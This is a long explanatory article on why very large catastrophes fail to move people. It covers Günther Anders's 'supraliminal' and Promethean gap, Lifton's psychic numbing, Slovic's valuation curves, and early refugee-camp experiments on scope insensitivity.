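# Apocalypse blindness, psychic numbing and scope insensitivity: why very large catastrophes fail to move people

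## The bomb, the philosopher and the psychologists

People often respond only slightly more strongly to a very large catastrophe than to a small one, and sometimes less strongly. Scholars in several fields have named versions of this failure: apocalypse blindness in philosophy, psychic numbing in psychiatry, compassion fade in psychology, and scope insensitivity in economics. The German philosopher Günther Anders gave the oldest of these descriptions in the 1950s, when he wrote that the effects of nuclear weapons were too large for anyone to imagine or feel.

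In the foreword to Eatherly and Anders's *Burning Conscience* (1962), the writer Robert Jungk recalled that a six-figure death toll in Japan had shattered people in 1945, and that the same public then grew used to the idea of nuclear war casualties ten and a hundred times higher. Forecasters even had a unit for such casualties, the "megadeath", meaning one million dead. Jungk campaigned against nuclear weapons and was giving an impression, not a measurement, but it is familiar behaviour for people to say, correctly and readily, that a weapon could kill millions and then carry on with their day as usual.

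Some of this inaction has ordinary explanations. People may think that nobody will ever use the weapon, or they may expect its use but see nothing that one citizen could do about it. Anders was describing a different case, in which someone accepts that the danger is real but fails to react because it is too big to take in. This case is hard to distinguish from ordinary doubt or helplessness, and much of the later research bears on it only indirectly.

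### Günther Anders and his texts

Anders (1902–1992) came from Breslau, then in Germany and now Wrocław, Poland. He grew up as Günther Stern, the son of William Stern, a psychologist now known mainly for his work on the intelligence quotient. He studied under Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, the leading figures of German phenomenology (the study of experience from the first-person point of view), and finished his dissertation in 1923. The University of Frankfurt later refused him the further qualification he needed for a university career, and he turned to journalism. According to Marcuse's *Günther Anders on the Web*, a Berlin editor with too many writers called Stern suggested that he name himself "something different", so he chose *Anders*, the German word for "different".

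He fled to Paris in 1933, after the Nazis took power, and reached the United States in 1936. During fourteen years of exile there he worked for the government's Office of War Information, taught at the New School for Social Research in New York and had a job among historical costumes in Hollywood. He later conceded that he could not have formulated his philosophy of technology without that job. *Appetite for destruction* (Van Munster and Sylvest, 2019) traces much of his thinking to these years. He heard about Hiroshima on the radio on 6 August 1945 and for a long time could not write about it. In a 1982 account reproduced on the website Aphelis, he said that his first, unsteady attempt came only in 1952 or 1953 and was hardly more than a confession that he could not picture what "we" had produced. By then he had settled in Vienna, where he became a leading voice of the anti-nuclear movement.

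Anders made his argument about catastrophe in several texts that are easy to confuse. The main one is *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (*The Obsolescence of the Human*), a collection of four essays from 1956. Its closing chapter, on the bomb and the roots of "apocalypse blindness", contains the fullest version of the argument. According to Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, Anders told a friend that the book was "cobbled together", but he also described everything he wrote afterwards as paraphrases of it. The American magazine *Dissent* printed a short excerpt from the bomb chapter in the spring of 1956. No full English version appeared until 2025, when the University of Minnesota Press published Christopher John Müller's translation. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, points out that the translation covers only part of the work, since Anders published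 a second volume in 1980.

Anders's "Commandments in the Atomic Age" appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German daily, in July 1957. Two years later his wife, Charlotte Zelka, translated them into English so that he could send them to Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot then in a military hospital in Texas. Commentary's *The Eatherly Case* describes Eatherly as the reconnaissance pilot who had word sent to the bomber that the weather over Hiroshima was satisfactory. The letters between the two men make up *Burning Conscience*.

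In 1958, between the "Commandments" and that correspondence, Anders travelled to Japan for an international conference against atomic and hydrogen bombs. He visited Hiroshima and kept a diary, which he published the next year. In February 1959 he taught a two-day seminar at the Free University of Berlin on the moral problems of the atomic age. The students asked him for a paper to discuss, and he left them the "Theses for the Atomic Age". An editor's note to the Spanish edition, Anders (2019), *Tesis para la Era Atómica*, dates the first printing to 1960 and the English translation to 1962. The "Theses" are a separate text from the "Commandments", though they repeat some of its ideas, and they contain his short definition of the "supraliminal".

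Anders wrote all this as a campaigner, and he overstated on purpose. He told the Berlin students that he had set down his theses "so that they would not come true". Pollmann quotes this remark in *The Second Death* as a key to Anders's rhetoric. Anders ran no experiments, so as psychology his claims are hypotheses, and other people had to find out how far they were true.

### The later researchers

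Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, went to Hiroshima in April 1962 while he was in Japan to study the country's youth. Zwigenberg (2023), in *Nuclear Minds*, writes that the photographs in the city's museum left Lifton and his wife "anxious, fearful and depressed". Lifton also met Kubo Yoshitoshi, a psychologist who had already studied survivors. Kubo had observed that they seemed calm, even when they talked about bomb tests, but showed great anxiety under certain stimuli. Lifton found the conversation unsatisfying, which helped him decide to do the research himself. He stayed to interview survivors, and six years later published *Death in Life*, which won a National Book Award. "Psychic numbing", his term for a reduced capacity to feel, came out of that work. Lifton later sat on the committee that drafted the entry for post-traumatic stress disorder in the American psychiatric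 manual of 1980. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which he had long advised, recorded his death in September 2025 at the age of 99.

Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, studied how people judge risks before he turned to this subject. In the 1990s he and several colleagues began running experiments on how people value lives. A typical experiment describes a programme that would save a certain number of people, varies one feature, such as how many others are in danger, and asks participants how much the programme is worth. Slovic took up Lifton's phrase "psychic numbing" and applied it to ordinary people who read about distant deaths, a much wider use than it had in Hiroshima. Experiments allow researchers to control conditions in a way that interviews do not, but the participants are usually responding to a paragraph of text on a rating scale, far from any catastrophe.

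A clean coastline has no market price, so economists needed another way to value its loss. From the 1960s onwards, some asked households how much they would pay to protect a particular lake or species, a method called contingent valuation. It became a legal matter after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. The state commissioned a survey of this kind to estimate the damage, and Exxon paid for research that questioned whether such surveys measure anything. One obvious check was whether people would offer more money to protect more nature. When the amounts hardly changed, critics concluded that the method was faulty. Anders would have looked for the fault in the respondents. The same result can support either explanation, and which one we accept affects what we do next.

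There is no known evidence that Lifton, Slovic or the economists drew on Anders. Lifton could have read him, since the *Dissent* excerpt, the "Commandments" and the "Theses" were all in print in the United States by the end of 1962. But Zwigenberg names other influences on the start of Lifton's study: the museum, the people he met in Hiroshima and the talk with Kubo. Slovic drew on Lifton. The economists were testing a survey technique and did not need Anders, a German philosopher whom, as Dawsey notes, the English-speaking world long neglected.

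If these lines of work really are separate, their agreement is somewhat stronger evidence than it would be if each had borrowed from the last. It may still be weaker evidence than it seems. Anders wrote about people who make or tolerate a weapon, Lifton interviewed people who had survived one, Slovic asked participants to judge programmes on paper, and the economists asked households how much they would pay to protect wildlife. A survivor who stops feeling in order to get through the day may have very little in common psychologically with a householder who offers the same sum for a small nature reserve as for a large one.

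### Thresholds and Weber's law

Anders took the word "supraliminal" from the psychology of the senses. *Limen* is Latin for threshold, and the absolute threshold of a sense is the weakest stimulus that a person detects half the time. Psychologists call stimuli below that threshold subliminal and those above it supraliminal, including every word one hears in a normal conversation. Anders used "supraliminal" much more narrowly, for a stimulus so large that it sets off no reaction.

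He was not quite right to believe that psychology had overlooked this possibility. Textbooks on sensation also describe an upper limit to what a sense can register, called the terminal threshold. Human ears, for example, do not pick up tones much above 20,000 cycles per second. But a limit on hearing is not evidence of whether feelings about other people's deaths have one.

Between the lower and upper limits, sensation follows a fairly regular pattern. Ernst Heinrich Weber, a German physiologist of the nineteenth century, found that the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the amount that is already there:

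ΔI / I = k

Here I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the smallest noticeable change, and k is a constant that depends on the sense. Suppose k is 0.02 for weights held in the hand. Someone holding 100 grams will notice an extra 2 grams, but someone holding 1,000 grams needs an extra 20 to notice a difference.

Weber's successor Gustav Fechner treated each just noticeable difference as an equal step in sensation and added up the steps. The result is a logarithmic curve, on which every tenfold increase in the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. If concern for deaths worked like this, the step from 10 deaths to 100 would feel as large as the step from one million to ten million, although the first adds 90 deaths and the second adds nine million.

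Applying Weber's findings about weights to lives is an analogy. Weber measured what people could tell apart, but a person may tell two death tolls apart and still care equally about both. The curve also predicts that sympathy will keep growing as the victims multiply, though more and more slowly. If sympathy instead stays level, falls or disappears, Weber's law cannot be the whole explanation.

### Effect sizes and replications

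Experiments on these questions usually compare groups. Researchers might tell one group about 100 victims and another about 10,000, ask both for a donation, and then work out how much of the variation in donations goes with the number of victims. Partial eta squared is a common measure of this:

η²ₚ = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_error)

SS stands for sum of squared deviations, a standard measure of variation. If the difference between the groups accounts for 6 units of variation, and 94 units remain among people who read the same text, partial eta squared is 6 / (6 + 94), or 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one. In a study with several factors, the formula leaves out the variation that the other factors explain, so values from experiments with different designs are not strictly comparable.

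Statistical significance concerns how surprising a result would be if there were no effect, so it depends on the number of participants as well as the effect size. A partial eta squared of 0.001 passes the usual test of significance in a two-group study of 10,000 people but falls far short in a study of 100. The difference between significance and effect size matters more here than in most of psychology, because scope insensitivity is a claim that something makes no difference. A study with too few participants can easily miss a difference that exists, and its authors may then wrongly report insensitivity.

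The opposite error is also common. Researchers who try many analyses and publish the one that worked will eventually find an effect by luck. If they run twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist, at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64 per cent. A preregistered replication guards against this. Researchers repeat an earlier study, normally with a larger sample, and before collecting any data they publicly record their hypothesis, sample size and exact analysis, so they cannot choose the analysis after seeing the result. If a replication shows no effect, it may have differed from the original in its wording, participants or decade, so one failure lowers confidence in an effect without disproving it.

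## Anders's claim that some catastrophes are too large to feel

### The Promethean gap

Anders started from the observation that people can do some things on a much larger scale than others. In his 1956 chapter on the bomb, he listed making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility as separate faculties, each with its own capacity. His example was the destruction of a large city. People can plan it and carry it out with the weapons they have built, but when they try to picture the result, they manage only a vague image of smoke, blood and rubble. They can feel and take responsibility for far less than they can imagine.

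Anders did not think it a defect that our capacities to build, imagine and feel differ in scale. Each has its own job, and a creature that could feel on the same scale as it could build would probably gain nothing. The differences become dangerous only when they grow so large that the capacities no longer deal with the same object, and a person can do something without ever having imagined or felt what it is.

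Anders thought technology had made some catastrophes too large to feel. In his view, the human powers of making and thinking can grow almost at will, but imagination grows much less and feeling hardly at all. *Reflections on the H Bomb*, an excerpt printed in Dissent, opens with the claim that people now regard their own power to destroy, rather than God, as infinite. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders wrote that earlier generations took it for granted that imagination goes beyond reality, while people today are "unable to conceive what we can construct". In the "Theses", he called his contemporaries inverted utopians because they could not imagine the world they were producing, whereas ordinary utopians cannot produce the world they imagine.

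Anders named this distance the Promethean gap, after Prometheus, the Titan who stole fire for humankind. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, defines it as the gap between what people can produce with technology and what they can imagine of its effects. This is its best-known form, but Anders also found the gap between other faculties, such as knowing and understanding. Everyone knows what a nuclear war would do, he wrote, but this knowledge is closer to ignorance than to understanding. Some people may even say "I know, I know" to avoid learning more.

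Anders ends his argument with a rule: "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." People often hold back from a terrible act because picturing the result horrifies them. That kind of restraint fails when the act is too large to picture or feel.

Anders explained his argument with three numbers. In the "Commandments", he wrote that we can at best repent the murder of one man, may be able to imagine ten deaths, and can easily destroy a hundred thousand people. The figures are illustrative and vary from text to text. In 1956 he wrote of people killing thousands in one passage and tens of thousands in another. But he always held that people can kill more than they can imagine, and imagine more than they can mourn.

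Anders expected readers to object that his claim only restated the old distinction between abstract thought, which covers a great deal, and perception, which takes in one thing at a time. He replied that destroying a city is not abstract thought, nor is picturing its destruction perception. The reply is fair, but it does not show that imagination and feeling have fixed capacities, since most people are bad at picturing anything they have never seen, whatever its size.

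The last step also assumes that imagination and feeling are the main things that restrain people. Law, habit, religious prohibition and fear of retaliation can stop people too, without anyone having to picture 100,000 deaths. Anders himself proposed a similar restraint at the end of the 1956 chapter. He suggested that individuals swear in public, like conscientious objectors, never to help make, test or use the bomb, an oath someone could keep while feeling very little.

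### Three readings of the supraliminal

Anders first used the word "supraliminal" in writing about history. In 1956 he explained that some events are too small for any historian to record, such as a nap he had taken one afternoon three years before, while others are too large. If Atlantis really sank, its end was not an event in the history of Atlantis, because that history was over. He called such events "historically supraliminal" and counted nuclear war among them. Pollman applies the phrase to his whole book.

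Anders had earlier used "supraliminal" to describe events, but in Thesis 11 of the "Theses" he defined it by how the mind responds. He called a stimulus supraliminal if it was too large to produce a reaction or set off any braking mechanism. He added that the greater the possible effect of our actions, the less we can picture it, repent of it or feel responsible for it.

These two statements differ slightly, and neither matches everything he had written earlier. Suppose the thought of killing one person arouses ten units of horror. If the number rises to 100,000, horror might have a ceiling and stay at ten. It might decline as the number grows, falling to, say, three. Or it might fail altogether and drop to zero.

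Anders's writings support three readings of this claim. His statement in the "Commandments" that feeling can manage one murder and no more implies that feeling has a ceiling. His 1956 statement that our inhibitions, fears and remorse shrink as our deeds grow implies that feeling declines. His definition of the supraliminal implies no reaction at all, as does his remark that the soul "goes on strike" at the thought of the apocalypse, which then remains only a word. In one sentence from 1956 he combined the first and third readings, saying that a faculty beyond its limit either stops working or no longer registers increases.

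Horror might level off, fall or disappear as the number of victims grows, and none of these patterns fits Fechner's logarithmic curve. Anders may not have cared which was true, because in every case people feel far too little. But his conclusion that the largest acts meet the least resistance requires horror to fall or disappear. Most people would find it almost impossible to kill one innocent person. If they felt the same horror at killing 100,000, they should find that almost impossible too, even though their horror would be far too small for the size of the act.

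Anders's rule could be defended as a claim about resistance per victim, but it would then no longer explain why anybody would press the button. Ten units of horror spread over 100,000 deaths comes to 0.0001 units per death, which is a smaller hindrance per person. That decrease follows from arithmetic wherever feeling has a ceiling.

In Thesis 11, Anders made a stronger claim, that it is incomparably easier to eliminate 100,000 people by pressing a button than to kill a single individual. This may well be true, but the comparison changes both the number of victims and the way they die. Killing one stranger with a button might be nearly as easy as killing 100,000, and killing 100,000 people by hand would presumably be worse than killing one. To find out how much the number matters, we would have to compare killing one person and killing 100,000 by the same method.

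Anders saw part of this difficulty. In the "Commandments" he said that mass killing is easy partly for technical reasons and partly because each person merely takes part in it. He also gave a "moral reason", that mass murder lies far outside the range of actions we can visualise and have feelings about. However, he offered no case in which only the number of people killed had changed.

### Those who kill and those who watch

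Compact's *Gunther Anders the Philosopher at the End of the World* compares the Promethean gap to the saying, often attributed to Stalin, that one death is a tragedy and a million deaths are a statistic. The two ideas overlap, but the saying is about people who hear of deaths, while Anders was at least as interested in the people who cause them. He wrote of repenting, which people do for their own acts, and of a brake, which helps only someone who is about to act.

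The difference between hearing of a catastrophe and causing one affects what counts as evidence for Anders's claim. An onlooker who feels nothing about a famine may give less money than he should, while a launch officer who feels nothing may turn the key. People often care more about harm they do themselves than about harm they hear of, so someone who is numb as an onlooker may not be numb as a launch officer. Slovic's participants judged life-saving programmes on paper, as onlookers, so experiments like his can provide evidence about onlookers but only weak evidence about people who cause the harm.

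Anders's own evidence about killers was weak. In 1956 he told the story of a bomber pilot who, when an interviewer asked what he had been thinking about during his mission, said he could not get his mind off the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator. Anders took this as proof that action had become separated from conscience, whether the pilot was being cynical or naive. But the pilot was far above his victims, following orders, and one of many people involved in the raid, so the story cannot show that he would have thought harder about a smaller number of dead.

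Claude Eatherly, the pilot with whom Anders exchanged letters, was a harder case for the theory. In a letter that Compact quotes, Anders asked him, "How should one repent 200,000?" Yet their book, *Burning Conscience*, presents Eatherly as a man tormented by guilt over killing on that scale. Anders could answer that Eatherly's remorse, however painful, was far too small for the number of deaths, and that it came after the bombing, too late to prevent it.

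In the last of his theses, Anders predicted that an atomic war would involve less hatred than any earlier war, because attackers and victims would never see each other. In Hiroshima he had noticed that victims rarely spoke of the people who had bombed them, and did so with little hatred. He found this lack of hatred macabre rather than peaceful. But he explained it by distance, which would weaken remorse in the same way even if there were only one victim.

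### Causes that do not depend on size

Anders called the Promethean gap the main root of apocalypse blindness and treated it as a feature of human beings in general. He also gave several causes specific to modern society, which could make people indifferent to much smaller dangers.

Anders thought one cause of apocalypse blindness was faith in progress, the belief that history improves by itself. In earlier centuries, he wrote, quite minor events had been enough to set off waves of terror and hope about the end of the world, but now that the end was actually possible, there was no panic at all. He argued that after generations of this faith, people saw anything bad as something that had not yet become better. They did not expect history to stop, and had no concept of a bad end. Even people who had given up the belief kept the attitude, because attitudes change more slowly than opinions.

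Anders used the American treatment of death as an example of how thoroughly progress had driven out the thought of an ending. Undertakers made up the dead to look alive, and advertisements on highways and in subways praised cemeteries as if they were holiday resorts. He also thought that people looked only a very short way into the future. In 1956, people counted 1967 as the future, but hardly anyone could think of the people of 2500 as their own great-grandchildren.

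This part of Anders's account is hard to reconcile with his claim about the limits of feeling. He held that the old expectation of judgement and hell had taught people a fear greater than anything they felt under dictators or bombing raids. If so, people can feel enormous fear, and its modern shortage depends more on what they believe than on how much they can feel. He could reply that people feared hell for themselves, whereas his scale concerns the deaths of others, although he said explicitly that the limits apply to all emotions, including fear.

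Anders thought the division of labour was another cause. He argued that a nuclear attack is divided into so many small steps that no one involved carries out the attack itself. Each specialist sees only one step and counts as conscientious if he performs it well. Anders expressed this idea in one of the many proverbs he made up for an imaginary country named Molussia, "dirt divided by a thousand is clean". He also compared a complicated organisation to an electrical resistor, because it absorbs moral inhibition as a resistor absorbs current.

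He believed that people learned this at work. Employees in a factory or an office contribute to a process whose purpose they did not choose and may not know, and nobody expects them to answer for the product. Someone who helps to make poison gas or a hydrogen bomb still counts as a decent worker. Anders used this to explain why defendants in trials for crimes against humanity had often seemed hurt or baffled when the court held them personally responsible. As they saw it, they had only done their part, as they would have in any other job. He was not excusing them, and he remarked that only chance had kept him from being one of their victims. Compact links the same fear to the title of *We, the Sons of Eichmann*, his later commentary on Adolf Eichmann, the official who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps.

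In the "Theses" Anders extended this argument from work to pressing a button. Work requires effort, and a person making an effort knows that he is doing something, but pressing a button takes almost no effort. The first button may set off a chain of others that ends in millions of deaths, and the person who pressed it sees none of those deaths. In 1956 Anders had already described people handing the decision itself to computers, which he called oracle machines. A computer could work out which losses were worth accepting, while the people around it disclaimed responsibility. Since such a calculation works only with finite quantities, he added, relying on it means treating human life from the start as something that can be traded.

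He also blamed what the English "Commandments" call the "competence-craze", the conviction that every problem belongs to some group of specialists. He thought people saw the bomb as a matter for politicians and soldiers. Because they were not permitted to meddle, they concluded that they did not have to, and that somebody else was dealing with the fear for them. The 1956 chapter puts this more generally: "What I cannot do is none of my business." Anders thought that many people under the Nazis had known about the extermination camps in some sense but had never taken the knowledge in, because they could not act on it.

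This explanation is similar to ordinary helplessness, but not the same. A helpless person sees the danger and does nothing because he thinks nothing would work. In Anders's version, having no way to act stops him from seeing the danger properly in the first place. The two would be hard to tell apart in a survey, but in both cases people should become more alert if they gain a real say in the matter. If the danger is simply too large to feel, there is no reason to expect that gaining a say would make them more alert.

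The remaining cause, Anders argued, is that people mistake the bomb for a weapon, and therefore for a means to an end. A means disappears into its purpose once it has done its work, as a road ends at its destination. The bomb cannot do this, because even its smallest effect would be greater than any political or military purpose, and would probably put an end to all purposes. He imagined an official whose job is to make hydrogen bombs more powerful every day, and who loses his mind when he realises that the improvements change nothing because each new bomb would end the world just as the last one would.

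Anders thought people made the bomb seem ordinary by putting it in the wrong category. He complained in the "Commandments" that people let governments manufacture it like toothpaste or refrigerators, and that somebody had named a hydrogen bomb test "Operation Grandpa". He considered even the term "atomic weapon" a kind of lie, because it classified the bomb before anyone had thought about it.

Anders's argument that the bomb cannot be a means to an end holds for an all-out nuclear war but not for every use of the bomb. The United States dropped two bombs in 1945 for limited purposes, and the world in which people have purposes survived. A government may also threaten to use the bomb to get something ordinary. Anders answered that no one has ever made a product whose only use is not to be used, and that the bomb had already been dropped on two cities. His answer gives good reason to distrust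 deterrence, but a threat can still be a means to an end, even if carrying it out would be madness.

Together, these causes may explain the indifference without any appeal to the size of the catastrophe. By Anders's own account, a worker in a poison-gas factory feels no responsibility for the product, and poison gas does not end the world. If routine work, distance and exclusion from decisions are enough to make people indifferent to a few hundred deaths, they would also make people indifferent to a hundred million, and we may not need the limits of feeling as a further explanation. Anders used both explanations and ranked the limits of feeling first, without testing one against the other.

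### Jaspers and the question of competence

In Thesis 17, Anders argued that there is no reason to think political and military leaders are better able than anyone else to imagine the danger of nuclear war. He was responding to the hope that the few who control the weapons might grasp such a war even if most people cannot. Anders attributed this hope to Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher who had published a book on the atomic bomb and the future of humankind.

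He had given his main argument in 1956. Leaders may know much more about the bomb, but the gap between knowing and understanding is the same for everyone. A commander-in-chief or president understands it no better than an infantryman or miner does. Power over the apocalypse had happened to fall to people who were as limited as the rest of us and used to thinking about finite interests, often only those of a party. Anders concluded that nobody is competent to deal with the bomb, so it is necessarily in incompetent hands.

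Anders did not think everyone was equally guilty. He objected to the phrase "suicide of mankind" because it spreads responsibility so widely that it gives those who control the bomb an excellent alibi. Most people never wanted or planned the bomb, but in his view they too became guilty if they understood what it meant and failed to warn others.

Anders's example of an incompetent leader was Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor. In April 1957 eighteen leading nuclear physicists opposed Adenauer's plans to equip the new German army with tactical nuclear weapons. He told them that they were not competent in such questions and should not interfere. Anders thought this proved Adenauer's own moral incompetence, because someone who treats the possible end of humankind as a special field with its own qualified staff has not understood it.

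The details of the quarrel suggest that competence in the ordinary sense did matter. According to the notes in the Spanish edition, Adenauer had described tactical nuclear weapons as harmless, and the physicists answered that they were as destructive as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. This was a disagreement about facts, and the physicists were right because they knew more than Adenauer did. A good decision about nuclear weapons also requires judging how an opponent will react and how likely an accident is, and people differ greatly in these skills even if none of them can picture a million dead.

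Anders's democratic argument was stronger. In a democracy, he wrote, citizens have the right and the duty to take part in decisions outside their own professions, and no decision is more public than one about everyone's survival. Citizens who take part in it can't fairly be accused of meddling, because it is their own affair. This argument does not depend on the Promethean gap. Even if generals had excellent imaginations, the people at risk would still be entitled to a say.

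A disagreement about policy underlay the dispute. According to Anders, Jaspers thought that only the threat of total annihilation could keep totalitarian powers in check, a view he shared with Adenauer's defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss. Anders replied that threatening everyone on earth with annihilation was itself totalitarian, because it left nobody anywhere to escape to. He added that a totalitarian government can change over time, whereas an atomic war would rule out any later change. Jaspers was weighing the danger of totalitarian rule against that of atomic war, and someone could decide either way without being blind to the bomb.

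### Whether a future war is a stimulus

Anders defined the supraliminal in terms borrowed from laboratories, where a stimulus is something present, such as a light, a tone or a weight in the hand. A war that has not happened yet is not present in this way. People read about it in a newspaper, where a sentence about ten million deaths is no stronger a stimulus than a sentence about ten. In an example Anders gave himself, people did not react to Albert Einstein's warning that general annihilation was looming ever more clearly, just as they do not react to other items in the news.

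Anders might reply that the stimulus is the war as people think of it. But he also held that they can hardly think of it and manage to picture only smoke and rubble. In that case, what they are responding to is not enormous. The word "supraliminal" suggests that people fail to feel because the stimulus is too strong, but much of what Anders described resembles having too little in mind to respond to. He also thought the end of humankind was hard to imagine because it would leave no world in which to imagine anything as missing.

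Anders's three numbers imply that imagination and feeling both fall short. If we can imagine ten deaths but repent only one, we fail to respond fully even to the deaths we can imagine. One way to test which limit is at work is to show people films of a destroyed city or have them listen to its survivors. They should feel more if the limit was in their imagination, but not if their feelings had already reached a limit.

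A future war is also uncertain, and it is reasonable to react less to something that may never happen. Anders paid little attention to this, and some of what he called blindness may have been a judgement about the odds. But a 1 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths amounts to 1,000 deaths on average, so uncertainty alone would not explain why someone felt less about that risk than about one certain death.

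### An age of anxiety, or of too little fear

The most obvious objection to Anders is that people in the 1950s were already afraid. Journalists and intellectuals commonly called the period an "age of anxiety". From 1958 the West German Social Democrats led a "Campaign against Atomic Death". According to Pollmann's short history of nuclear fear, *Apokalypse für Anfänger* (2018), protests continued outside parliament, and Anders regarded himself as their philosophical mentor. Pollmann observes that such fear is nothing new and comes and goes in waves.

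In 1956 Anders accepted that the years of dictatorship, war and burning cities had been an age of anxiety, but he argued that the word had since become a commodity. It appeared in expensive magazines and in advertisements for sleeping pills. Everybody talked about fear, but very few did so because they were afraid. He found less real fear in people's response to the bomb than an influenza epidemic would cause, and he called his own time the "age of inability to fear".

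Anders suggested that one reason, unrelated to technology or human nature, was that the bomb arrived at the worst possible moment. In 1945 millions of people were going to bed without fear of the police or an air raid for the first time in years, and they did not want to face a new terror. In the "Theses" he was less charitable, calling the slogan about anxiety a tool that served people who did not want the public to become truly frightened, because those who believe they are already afraid will not ask whether they are afraid enough.

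Anders said that he found no fear at all. Surveys could check this claim about the public, and the comparison with influenza provides a measure, but he cited no surveys. The protests of 1958 came after his book, so they do not show that he was wrong in 1956, but he repeated the diagnosis in 1959, when protests were under way. He had already argued in the book that organised campaigns confirmed how acute the danger was but did not prove that millions were waiting in fear for the end.

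Anders demanded an "amount of fear that corresponds to the magnitude of the apocalyptic danger". This is a claim about how afraid people ought to be, so no survey can refute it. If the danger is the end of everything, any fear we find will be too small, even that of a crowd of terrified protesters. The demand may be right as a moral standard, but falling short of it doesn't show that something is wrong with people's feelings.

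Anders allowed one exception, for scientists. He wrote that there was real agitation among them and called it the first case of apocalyptic fear among people who were not religious. Scientists had the same human limits as everyone else and faced a danger just as large. But they knew more about the bomb, and some had helped to build it, so they could hardly think it was none of their business.

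## Psychophysical numbing and fading compassion

### Curves for the value of many lives

Anders left it unclear whether feeling levels off, shrinks or vanishes as the number of deaths grows. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Paul Slovic (2007) wanted to explain why decent people repeatedly ignore genocide. He drew and compared several curves showing how the value people put on saving lives might depend on the number of lives.

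The simplest model of the value of saving lives is a straight line. Every life counts equally, so saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. Slovic offered this as a standard for how people should value lives, along with a steeper curve for losses large enough to threaten a whole society. He did not think either described what people feel.

He thought a concave curve came closer, one that climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Fechner had proposed a logarithm for sensations, but the psychologist S. S. Stevens later found that a power function fits them best:

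v(N) = N^b

Here N is the number of lives, v is their felt value and b is a constant. If b is 1, the result is the straight line. If b is 0.5, the felt value is the square root of N, so saving 100 lives feels worth only ten times as much as saving one. Slovic thought we would hardly feel the difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. On the square-root curve, the eighty-eighth life adds about 0.05, whereas the first added 1.

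The exponent of 0.5 comes from studies of brightness. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) cite an experiment on how large people perceive wars to be, which gave an exponent of 0.32 for deaths. They take this to mean that a war with nine times as many dead seems three times as large, but that ratio belongs to an exponent of 0.5. With 0.32, the war would seem only about twice as large. When the experimenters presented the same casualties as deaths per day rather than per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, so perceived size increased almost in proportion to deaths. This is evidence against a fixed limit on how many deaths people can take in, because a change of wording should not remove such a limit.

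Slovic thought even the concave curve understated psychic numbing. It implies that people respond strongly to the first deaths and keep responding as the toll rises, which did not fit the apathy he saw towards the killings in Rwanda and Darfur. He therefore also drew a collapsing curve, in which feeling rises from zero when nobody is in danger to a peak at one victim, begins to fall at two, and collapses at some larger number. He gave no formula, but from one life upwards a power function with a negative exponent, such as −0.5, has the right shape.

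The table gives the values of these curves for 1, 10 and 100,000 lives. It also includes the flat line that Anders's account would require if feeling has a ceiling.

| Curve | b | 1 life | 10 lives | 100,000 lives | Matching claim in Anders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100,000 | None |
| Square root | 0.5 | 1 | 3.2 | 316 | None |
| Perceived size of wars | 0.32 | 1 | 2.1 | 40 | None |
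| Level | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Feeling has a ceiling |
| Collapse | −0.5 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.003 | Feeling declines |

Anders defined the supraliminal as a stimulus that produces no reaction, so under his definition the value for 100,000 lives would be zero. A power function never reaches zero, but no questionnaire could distinguish 0.003 from zero.

The numbers in the table are totals. On the square-root curve, 100,000 lives have a total value of 316, or about 0.003 each, whereas on the collapsing curve all 100,000 lives together have a value of 0.003.

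### A fixed number saved from a larger total

All these curves describe how value changes with the number of lives. Psychophysical numbing is the different claim that people value saving a fixed number of lives less when more people are in danger. Writers often merge the two, partly because one can lead to the other.

Suppose one programme saves 4,500 people in a camp of 11,000, and another saves 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. Someone who counts only the lives saved, on the square-root curve, values both rescues at √4,500, or about 67. Now suppose this person imagines that everyone in the camp would otherwise be lost, and sees the rescue as reducing that loss. In the small camp, the felt loss falls from √11,000 to √6,500, a drop of about 24. In the large one, it falls from √250,000 to √245,500, a drop of about 4.5. Saving 4,500 lives now seems more than five times as valuable in the small camp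 as in the large one.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues based their prediction of numbing on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of decisions under risk. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses and become less sensitive to further changes as either grows.

But people may also prefer the small camp simply because they judge by percentages, even if their feelings about death have not flattened. The programme saves 1.8 per cent of the large camp but 41 per cent of the small one, which sounds like a success.

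Slovic describes an experiment that shows how strong this attraction to percentages can be. Different groups of students rated their support for new airport safety equipment. Those who read that it would save 98 per cent of 150 lives at risk supported it more than those who read that it would save 150 lives. Support fell as the percentage dropped, but even saving 85 per cent of 150 lives, about 128 people, received more support than saving all 150. Slovic's explanation is that 150 lives are hard to judge in isolation, while 98 per cent is clearly close to the maximum.

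### Refugee camps and research grants

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues ran their first study in the summer of 1994, when more than a million people had fled from Rwanda into Zaire. They asked 54 students in a statistics course to imagine themselves as officials of a small developing country who had to compare government programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 lives by supplying clean water to refugees with cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with two domestic programmes, one for roads and one for jobs, rather than with each other. The researchers recoded the responses to a scale from −6 to +6, with positive numbers favouring the refugees.

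The small camp scored 0.45 on average and the large one −0.20, a modest difference that moved the average preference from slightly for the refugees to slightly against them. At the end, the researchers asked the students directly whether it was better to save the 4,500 in the small camp or the large one. About 44 per cent chose the small camp, 42 per cent had no preference and 14 per cent chose the large camp, although nearly all had just confirmed that both programmes would save the same number.

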